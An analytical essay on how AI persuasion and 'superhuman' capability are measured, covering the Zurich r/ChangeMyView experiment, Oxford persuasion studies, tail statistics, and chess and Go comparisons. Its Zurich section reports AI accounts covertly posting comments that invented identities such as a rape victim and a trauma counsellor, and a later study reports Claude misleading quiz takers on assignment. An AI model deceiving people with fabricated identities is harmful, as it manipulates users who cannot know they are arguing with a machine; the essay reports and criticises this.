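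The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the "Generic" condition, the models received only the post. In "Personalization", they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In "Community Aligned", the researchers used GPT-4o after training it further on comments that had won deltas.

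| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4th | 98.2nd |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7th | 96.5th |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9th | 75.4th |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

Personal details made little difference, and imitating winning comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive. The two best conditions won deltas more than six times as often as people did. The human figure covers only direct replies to the poster, which must challenge the poster's view under the forum's rules, so it is a fairer baseline than the 1% for all comments.

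These results also show that a probability of superiority can be very different from a percentile. Suppose a random comment from the Personalization condition is paired with a random human comment, and a comment wins if it earned a delta and the other didn't. The AI comment wins about 17.5% of the time and the human comment about 2%. The remaining 80% are ties, nearly all because neither earned a delta. Splitting the ties evenly gives the AI a probability of superiority of about 58%. OpenAI's method would therefore have put the AI at the "58th percentile", based on the same comments that put it at the 99th percentile of users.

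### How strong the comparison is

The researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts, discarding those that later disappeared from the forum. Posters who delete their posts may differ from those who don't. But if the deletions were spread evenly across the three conditions and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rate in the two best conditions would still have been about 8%, roughly three times the human rate.

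The AI comments also had the advantage of arriving early, on average about 15 minutes after the post, but according to the abstract, the results held up when the researchers allowed for this. The count favoured people in another respect, because a human comment got credit for a delta awarded at any point in the exchange that followed it. The AI accounts seem rarely to have argued back, since the released archive has 1,532 of their comments spread over 1,515 discussions.

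Each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. Another language model compared the drafts in pairs over four knockout rounds, and the accounts posted the winner. If the quality of drafts followed a bell curve and the judge always picked the better one, the winner would average 1.77 standard deviations above a typical draft, at about the 96th percentile. Real judges make mistakes, so the gain was smaller, but nobody has published by how much. Selection is a legitimate part of an AI system, since extra drafts take little compute, though very few people write 16 replies and post the best. The results describe the whole system, not a chatbot's first attempt.

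Many of the comments also invented identities or experiences. The moderators' statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify all 1,532 comments and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity and nearly two thirds appealed to first-hand experience. Earlier research on the forum had found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions.

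Some commenters presumably lie too, but most have only their own experience to draw on. An honest commenter does not compete under the same conditions as a system that can claim to be a nurse in one discussion and a veteran in the next. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether the invented identities won more deltas, so we don't know how much those identities contributed to the AI's lead.

### Who the users and "experts" were

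"All users" in the Zurich abstract means people who had posted at least 30 comments on r/ChangeMyView in the year before the experiment. The "experts" had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began. The 30-comment minimum excludes most people who ever comment there, if the forum's early years are a guide. In the main part of the archive that Tan and colleagues collected from those years, participants averaged about 16 posts and comments over 28 months.

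A count of past deltas measures output, so people can raise it by posting a lot. At the average success rate of 2.7%, someone would collect 30 deltas after about 1,100 direct replies without being more persuasive than average. The experts seem to have been better than other users, since about 25% of them had a higher success rate than the Community Aligned condition, compared with 11% of all users. But they were frequent winners on one forum, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later recruited professional canvassers and champion debaters for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

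Rates based on as few as 30 comments are very noisy. A user with the average success rate has a 44% chance of winning no deltas in 30 attempts. A user with a true rate of 10%, a little over half the Personalization condition's rate, has a 7% chance of winning six or more and so finishing ahead of that condition. At this minimum, a single delta can also move a user from below both of the best AI conditions to above them, since five deltas from 30 comments is 16.7%, just below both, and six is 20%.

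This noise probably made the AI look slightly worse. Far more people have true rates just below the AI's than above it, so luck in the measured rates will move more people ahead of the AI than behind it. According to the abstract, other cut-offs for comments and deltas gave similar results.

The uncertainty about the AI's own rate matters more. The true rate for Personalization could plausibly be as low as 13%, which is between the 9.0% that ranked at the 75th percentile of experts and the 16.8% that ranked at the 96th. The AI's true rank among experts could therefore be well below the reported 98th percentile. The abstract calls the experts a "small subset" without giving their number. If there were 100, the 98th percentile would depend on the results of two people.

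### The claim about existential risk

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes the 99th and 98th percentiles as "critically approaching" thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. This refers to the Exceptional level of "Levels of AGI", which starts at the 99th percentile. The paper's percentiles are close to that cutoff but measure something different.

Morris and colleagues worried about extinction from general systems, whereas the Zurich accounts did one task on one website. The framework also rates Stockfish, a narrow system, as Superhuman, and nobody takes that to mean a chess engine threatens humanity. The comparison group also differed from the framework's, because r/ChangeMyView regulars are not a representative sample of adults who can argue.

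The percentile does little to support the worry that persuasion is more dangerous than chess. The worry is reasonable, since a system that can talk people into things may not need many other skills. But only 18% of the comments won a delta, even though the posters had invited others to change their minds and could award one for a partial concession. The experiment did not test how far the same system could move someone who did not want to be persuaded and had something to lose.

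### Reception and publication

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

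The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but replied that it had no power to block publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the insights important. The moderators also questioned the study's design and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data without experimenting on anyone.

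Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The extended abstract still circulates, but it gives only a summary of the methods. Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that the archive doesn't identify which condition or model produced each one, so outsiders can't use it to recalculate the success rates behind the 99th-percentile figure.

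## Persuasion measured against trained and professional persuaders

The people in the Reddit comparisons were unpaid volunteers, and few had training in persuasion. Other researchers have compared AI with people who had money at stake or years of practice.

Early tests against experts found little difference. In an experiment with 4,955 participants, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* found that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. *This House Debates AI* tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time, yet its average score placed it 6th out of 21, ahead of three quarters of the people. When debaters are closely matched, a score slightly above the middle can be enough to outrank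 most of them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied widely between studies, and differences in model, topic and format accounted for about 82% of that variation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says there were only seven studies. With so few, several explanatory factors will account for most of the variation almost automatically.

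### Laypeople with a bonus at stake

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary people who could earn a bonus for persuading well. The study recruited 1,242 Americans online, some of whom took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either another participant or Claude, tried to influence their answers over chat. For each question, the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. One question asked whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization, which never existed, had no written language. The most persuasive participants earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee. The most accurate quiz takers earned the same bonus, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice.

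People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Helpful advice raised this to 78.0% when it came from a person and 82.4% when it came from Claude. Misleading advice lowered it to 62.4% when it came from a person and 55.1% when it came from Claude, nearly twice as large a drop.

The bonus may not have strongly motivated the human persuaders. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and someone who doubts they will be among the best has little reason to write more. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Schoenegger and colleagues found that quiz takers complied less after confidently rejecting one of Claude's wrong answers, but they showed no such reaction to human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 clearly beat the earlier human persuaders only when it was misleading the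 quiz takers.

These comparisons use averages, so they don't show how many individual persuaders did better than Claude or how a more skilled group would have done.

### A tournament, champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several groups of human persuaders of increasing skill. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or with one of 295 human persuaders. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, published the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November.

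Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on three scales from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points, after adjusting for their initial ratings. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, told to focus on providing information.

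The weakest human group was 132 random laypeople from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth got an extra £10. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. Entrants averaged only about eight conversations each, so some of the 87 in the main experiment probably qualified through luck.

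These selected laypeople earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Their bonuses averaged about £8, whereas someone as persuasive as the AI would have averaged £15.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the 56 were world champions and eleven were continental champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, and the other groups argued the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, practised on the platform and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They earned an average of about £8.50 per conversation under the same bonus formula.

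After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have said there.

Finally, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and were told the topics a week ahead, but had no paid preparation or practice on the platform.

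| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

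The AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople and about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. The stronger human baseline roughly halved the AI's lead, but the AI still led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The last row's comparison differs slightly from the others because it compares the coached debaters only with the AI's results in their own experiment. On that basis, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. But the debaters improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

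The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople. They normally work by talking, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage, but the result is still a reason not to assume that professionals make the strongest baseline. A study that recruited only canvassers would have reported a larger AI lead than one that recruited only debaters.

### What happened at human typing speed

The AI had an advantage over all the human persuaders in the length and speed of its replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a constrained version of the AI that averaged about 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

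The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, so the restriction removed essentially all of the AI's lead over the debaters. The constrained AI was still about twice as persuasive as the random laypeople, if results from separate experiments are comparable.

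The researchers' explanation is that an AI that writes more can include more facts. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to between four and five. They matched the constrained AI with well under half as many claims, so they must have been doing something else well. It also matters whether the claims were true. Some models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were much less accurate.

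These results support two claims about "superhuman" persuasion. In a text chat without limits on speed or length, the AI was more persuasive than any group of people tested. At human speed and length, it was about as persuasive as very well-prepared champion debaters. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting what a chatbot will do on a website, since few companies would make their chatbot wait a minute and a half before replying. The restricted result is more useful for judging whether the AI is better at choosing what to say.

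Some of the study's rules also slowed down the human persuaders. They couldn't paste text or start typing while waiting for a reply, both of which would have let a canvasser or debater reuse prepared arguments. The researchers needed the paste ban to keep out AI-written text, but they acknowledge it may have handicapped people compared with ordinary online messaging.

Much of the AI's lead could disappear in spoken conversation, though these experiments didn't test that. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. An AI speaking aloud would have to keep to roughly the pace of human speech, because listeners can't take in 294 words at once.

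### Donations and fading effects

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. In the June version of the paper, the AI increased donations by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, both compared with the control group.

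This is the basis for the claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" than professional canvassers. The difference of 10.8 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence. At the top of that range, the AI would have been only about 1.3 times as effective.

The stakes were also very low. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, says the main objection to this result is that donations of less than a pound may not predict real giving. The firm's past donors to Save the Children had given about £36.50 each, many times the whole bonus. Canvassers may be much better at asking for that much than at persuading someone to give a few more pence.

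In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, about ten months after most of the conversations with laypeople and debaters and about five months after the canvassers' experiments. The effects on attitudes had faded substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The AI's leads in the table therefore apply to people's views immediately after one conversation. A campaign that talks to voters months before an election would need to know how much of the lead remains by then.

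### Did any individual beat the AI?

If people differ enough in persuasiveness, many individuals could beat an AI that leads the human average by a few points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each persuader in the experiments with laypeople and debaters. They made 318 estimates for 275 people because they assessed the 43 coached debaters both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments.

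But these estimates don't show what each person's conversations actually averaged. The researchers used a statistical method that pulls each person's result towards the average of their group, which statisticians call shrinkage. Its purpose is to keep someone with a few lucky conversations from looking like a genius. In a simple version,

weight on the person's own result = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness within the group, s is the standard deviation of results from one conversation to the next, and n is the person's number of conversations. The rest of the weight goes to the group average.

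The selected laypeople averaged 7.2 points and had about 11 conversations each. If τ were 2.1 points and s were 20, for example, a person's own result would get a weight of only 11%. Someone whose conversations averaged 20 points, well above the AI, would get an estimate of 8.6. Shrinkage is sensible here, because most such people would have been lucky, but it also makes it unlikely that any individual's estimate would exceed the AI's, even if one or two people really were better.

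The researchers then fitted a normal curve to each group and calculated the chance that a new person from that group would beat the AI. The chance was highest for the selected laypeople, at 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

As a check, they repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Of the 318 estimates, 3 were nominally above the AI, meaning each passed a one-sided test at the 5% level. The paper compares this with the roughly 16 (5% of 318) that chance alone would produce.

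That comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Chance would produce 16 such results if every persuader were as good as the AI, but the group averages suggest they were several points worse. In that case, with the same assumed variation of 20 points between conversations, chance would produce about one. Three is slightly more than that, but not enough to show that anyone matched the AI.

The check would also miss most exceptional people. After 11 conversations, a persuader who was truly 5 points better than the AI would pass only about a fifth of the time. The check is therefore good evidence that people like those tested rarely beat the AI, but weak evidence of how rare the exceptions are. The figure of 0.09% comes mostly from the normal curve.

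### What a heavier tail would change

If a group follows a normal curve and 0.09% of its members are above the AI, the AI is 3.12 standard deviations above the group's average. The selected laypeople averaged 6.7 points below the AI, so their standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The example's value of τ comes from this calculation.

Now replace the normal curve with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, keeping the same average and the same standard deviation. This is also a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve, but far from the centre it thins out like a power law with an alpha of 3. With x as the number of standard deviations above the average, the share of people above that point is

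share above = 1/2 − (1/π) × (arctan(x) + x / (1 + x²))

where the arctangent is in radians. At x = 3.12, this gives 0.62%, or about one person in 160. The heavier tail makes people who beat the AI about seven times as common, without changing the average or the spread.

The change is much larger for the elite debaters. The researchers detected no differences in skill among them with their model, so they used a standard deviation of 0.7 points pooled across the groups. By that measure, the AI is about 8 standard deviations above the debaters' average.

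| Group | AI's distance above the group average | Chance of beating the AI, normal curve | Chance of beating the AI, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | 3.12 standard deviations | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 160 |
| Elite debaters | 8 standard deviations | less than 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 2,500 |

These figures are illustrations, and no data suggest that this t distribution is the right one. But the experiment couldn't have ruled it out. Both curves predict that about six of 275 people would be more than two standard deviations above the average. The curves differ noticeably only further out, where the study had almost no participants, and the noise in each person's results would hide much of that difference.

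Even with the original 0.09%, many people could be more persuasive than the AI. The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of a sample meant to represent the UK. If the same percentage applied to the top tenth of the UK's 55 million or so adults, about 5,000 people could beat the AI. With the t distribution, it would be about 34,000. Either way, the AI would be above the 99.9th percentile of adults.

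The strongest evidence against a heavy tail is how little the persuaders differed. The selected laypeople averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so someone at their 90th percentile would be about 2.2 times as persuasive as someone at their 10th. The same ratio was at least 29 among the American professors in the earlier study of research productivity. Elite debaters were also only modestly more persuasive than random laypeople, at 8.3 points against 4.7, despite having competed for an average of nearly nine years.

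Typing speed may be part of the reason, since it limits everyone. If facts are persuasive and nobody can type many of them in 14 minutes, a brilliant persuader has little chance to do much better than a good one. Typing was also one of the jobs in which performance showed little sign of a long tail.

A small spread doesn't rule out rare exceptions. If one person in 1,000 were far more persuasive than the rest, a sample of 275 people would have only about a 24% chance of including at least one of them. At most, these data support the conclusion that persuasiveness in short text chats probably doesn't vary widely between people. A small number of people might still beat the AI.

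### The persuaders nobody tested

The experiments did not include salespeople, negotiators or politicians. These groups might contain better persuaders than debating champions, who practise winning over judges under formal rules rather than changing strangers' opinions. The amateurs selected from one tournament of 1,154 entrants were only about a point behind the debaters, which suggests that the debaters were not at the limit of human ability. A tournament with a million entrants might find people better than either group.

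Tadepalli writes that the best AIs "now out-persuade the best humans we can find", and describes them as superhuman on paper. Kobi Hackenburg also used the word when he previewed the results at Cambridge in March 2026, in a talk titled "Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The paper is more careful. Its June version concluded that AI was a more capable conversational persuader than the most expert people the researchers could recruit. The evidence supports only the narrower claim in the November revision, which is limited to text-based conversation and "the expert humans we tested".

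Linch accepts that the AIs robustly beat experts in these experiments but places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Much of this disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Linch counts building relationships, holding the public's attention and shaping what people want, and cites Henry Kissinger's diplomacy and Bill Clinton's political conversations as examples of peak human ability. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that an AI's advantage over persuaders who are strangers to the audience may not extend to those the audience knows and trusts.

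A politician such as a former president can change minds partly because he is famous and trusted, so it is hard to say how much of his influence is skill. The experiments removed this advantage by hiding every persuader's identity. This makes them a fairer test of skill under fixed conditions, but a poor guide to what the most influential people achieve.

The experiments also left out the difficulty of getting someone to listen. Participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, whereas a canvasser, as Tadepalli points out, has to keep people from shutting the door. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported a reply rate of only 1.7%. If those who replied moved by about 12.8 points, as people did in the experiments, and the others didn't move at all, the average effect would be about 0.2 points per voter contacted. A canvasser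 who moved people by 6.9 points, as in the experiments, would match that by getting just over 3% of people to talk, although a chatbot could contact far more voters for the same money.

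## Better than every human

The persuasion experiments could not show that the AI was better than every human, because someone who didn't take part might be able to beat it. "Levels of AGI" has levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, then a top level for a system that outperforms "100% of humans". The 99th percentile of a large group hardly changes when one person joins or leaves, but the 100% mark is the best person's score, so it depends on how many people there are, how long the tail is and whom the comparison includes.

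### The best of N people

Suppose the scores of N people are independent draws from the same distribution. The best of them is below some level x only if all of them are, so

chance that the best of N scores below x = (share of the distribution below x)^N

Now choose x so that a share 1/N of the distribution lies above it. For any large N, the chance that nobody reaches x is then about 37% (1/e). The best person does better than x about 63% of the time, so x is a reasonable estimate of the typical best. The quantile formulas from earlier turn it into a score if p is set to 1/N. For a power law with a minimum of m, this gives

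typical best = m × N^(1/alpha)

| Number of people | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Lognormal (median 1, sigma 1) | Power law (minimum 1, alpha 3) | Power law (minimum 1, alpha 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 116 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 400 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 8 billion | 6.3 | 560 | 2,000 | 89,000 |

Going from a million people to a billion raises the typical best by about 1.2 standard deviations if skill follows a bell curve, and multiplies it by 32 if skill follows a power law with an alpha of 2. The average best is higher than the typical best because occasional extreme results pull it up. The difference is only about 0.1 standard deviations on the bell curve, but on that power law the average best is 1.77 times the typical one.

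The step from beating 99% of people to beating everyone is therefore large even when the tail is thin. On a bell curve, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 90th is 1.3 standard deviations, from the 90th to the 99th is 1.0, and from the 99th to the best of a billion people is 3.7. On the power law with an alpha of 2, skill rises by 9 from the minimum to the 99th percentile, and by about 31,600 from there to the best of a billion.

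Chess gives an idea of how long this step can take. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. If serious players average 1500 with a standard deviation of 300, the 99th percentile is about 2200. At a steady pace, programs would have spent 16 of the forty years between the 99th percentile and the world champion's level.

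The best human at a skill is rarely the best of eight billion people, because most people never take up a given skill. The best chess player is the best of the millions who learned the game seriously, but the best player of a newly invented game may be the best of a hundred. "Better than every human" is therefore a much weaker claim about the new game.

### Whose best?

"Better than every human" can mean better than the best person alive or better than the best who ever lived. If skill follows a bell curve, the choice usually makes little difference, because the best of a billion people is on average only about 0.16 standard deviations ahead of the second best. If skill follows a power law with an alpha of 2, the best person is typically 1.4 times as good as the runner-up, and more than twice as good a quarter of the time. If that person died, the bar for "better than everyone alive" would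 typically fall by 29%.

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804 points, only 12 ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. Carlsen's peak was 2882, in 2014. By one estimate, Deep Blue played at about 2850, which would make it better than anyone today but worse than Carlsen at his peak. Ratings from different decades are only roughly comparable, but a claim that a system is superhuman should still include a date.

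A single expert who does better than a system is enough to refute the claim that it is better than every human. This standard is strict, since a program that reads X-rays better than every radiologist but one would fail it and still improve the readings at nearly every hospital. It is also hard to show that no such expert exists. If 300 randomly chosen people all lose to a system, up to about 1% of the population could still beat it (at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million people. Chess avoids this problem because its players are already ranked and a system only needs to beat the few at the top, but there is no such ranking for persuasion.

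A team can beat a system that beats each of its members. Suppose each of ten mathematicians can solve 30% of the problems in some collection, independently of the others, and they can all recognise a correct solution. Together they solve 97%. A system that solves 60% solves twice as many problems as each mathematician, but far fewer than the team.

If people may use any tool, they may use the AI system itself, and someone who copies its answers will do as well as it does. No publicly available system could then be better than every human. It is more useful to ask whether a person using the system does better than the system alone.

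Whether a system counts as better than humans also depends on cost. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that preceded the games of ARC-AGI-3. Paid online workers averaged about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, generating about 57 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a cost of around $3,000 per puzzle. That is about 600 times the $5 or so that a person would have cost. The comparison also depends on the date, because the price of a result can fall without the system getting any better at the puzzles.

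Chess programs are at the other extreme. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the world champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time.

### Chess, the clear case

The best chess programs are superhuman under all of these definitions. Even on a laptop, they beat everyone alive and would beat everyone who has ever lived. Measuring how far ahead they are is harder than it looks.

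*CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a rating list for chess programs, rates Stockfish 18 at 3612, 808 points above Carlsen. Under the standard formula, he would score about one point in every hundred games. But programs on these lists mostly play one another, so the lists measure the gaps between programs much better than the gap between programs and people. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Carlsen's rating is 1,025 points below the first and 1,289 below the second, and I wouldn't put much trust in any of the three gaps.

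Handicap games are more informative because people play in them. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs special versions of Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, that start without some of their pieces. A group independent of the main project made these versions. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slow match with prize money in which Leela started most games without a rook. In those 31 games, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Based on these and other games, the post estimates that at slow time limits Leela would be evenly matched with a 2400-rated player when it starts without a rook, and with a 2600-rated player when it starts without a knight. If ratings predict results in these games as they do between humans, Carlsen would score about 76% with an extra knight, so the program's lead over the best human in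 slow chess would be worth less than a knight.

In fast chess, Leela can give up more material and still beat top players. Nakamura scored two points in 16 blitz games in which Leela started without a knight. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, this was better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a single win. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura also lost a blitz match by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook. In its post *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. According to the post, Leela's results should get noticeably worse with every extra minute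 on the clock.

Chess programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19. Percentile rank among humans doesn't reflect this gain, because both versions outperform 100% of humans, as every leading program has for about twenty years.

### Go, where the better player can lose

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any professional in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the second program learned to win more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

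The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat anyone almost every time.

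Professionals lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the adversary, and the adversary loses to amateurs. No single rating can describe these results, because a rating puts the players in one order. Pelrine's wins show that KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play well but vulnerable to an opponent who has studied its weakness. They don't make him a better Go player than the professionals. Human champions also face opponents who study them. A champion who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to lose another, but the copy of KataGo in these games could not learn from its defeats.

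Retraining has not solved the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries defeated all of them. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version of KataGo, then beat that version in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. KataGo beats every human who plays normally but fails this test, so anyone who claims that a system is "better than every human" should say whether they mean its typical results or the worst results a determined opponent can cause.

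### A ladder without percentiles

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, ranks systems by comparing them with the people who build or operate them, rather than by percentile. Most of its examples come from chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that the people can't | chess programs in 1966 against a master |
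| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, but with some surprising moves | chess programs in 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | sometimes wins and sometimes loses | a home computer in 1991 against a strong amateur |
| High-human | as good as exceptionally able people | chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | human advice no longer improves its play | chess programs in about 2016 |
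| Strongly superhuman | far beyond people, or wins in ways they don't understand | computer arithmetic; Go programs from 2017 |
| Optimal | nothing could do better | checkers programs in 2007 |

Half of the ladder's levels are at or above the point where human percentiles end. The efficient level also answers the question about tools, and researchers could test it directly by letting experts overrule a system and checking whether the results improve. The entry has thin evidence for placing chess at that level. It says that teams of people and programs had begun to lose to programs alone, but that remark is marked as needing a citation.

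The levels don't always come in this order. Optimal play at noughts and crosses, for instance, is not superhuman. A system with strange weak spots can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. KataGo fits this description well, since even a novice can learn to see the threat to the ring. The ladder's definitions use words such as "exceptionally able" and "always" without attaching numbers to them, so two people could reasonably put the same system on different levels.

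### When the examiners are human

A system could also pass the best human without anyone noticing. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans, which is a stricter standard than beating the best person. He argues that many current tests could not detect that level of ability. He imagines researchers in 1970 who grade chess programs by asking grandmasters to judge their moves. This would have worked well for decades, because better programs would have made moves that grandmasters liked. It would have started to fail by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters liked best were no longer always the ones that won.

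An answer key written by experts can make a perfect system look worse than one that imitates the experts. Suppose experts wrote the key for a yes-or-no test and got 90% of it right. A system that is also right 90% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently, will match the key on 82% of questions. A perfect system will match it on 90%, and a system that has learned to imitate the experts, mistakes included, will match it on 100%.

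Manheim's most worrying examples are medical. If a system spots a cancer that no doctor can see, the test will count the finding as a false alarm unless someone checks a year later whether the patient became ill. If the system recommends a better treatment that doctors consider unsafe, they will reject it, and nobody will find out that it was better.

This argument doesn't apply where something other than expert opinion decides the result, as Manheim accepts for competitive games and for mathematics that people can check. Games between chess programs show which is stronger, and events show whether a forecast was right. When Manheim wrote, he thought coding systems were still below human level. The 2026 AtCoder finals made that judgement out of date, and the organizers could see this because tests, rather than judges, score the entries.

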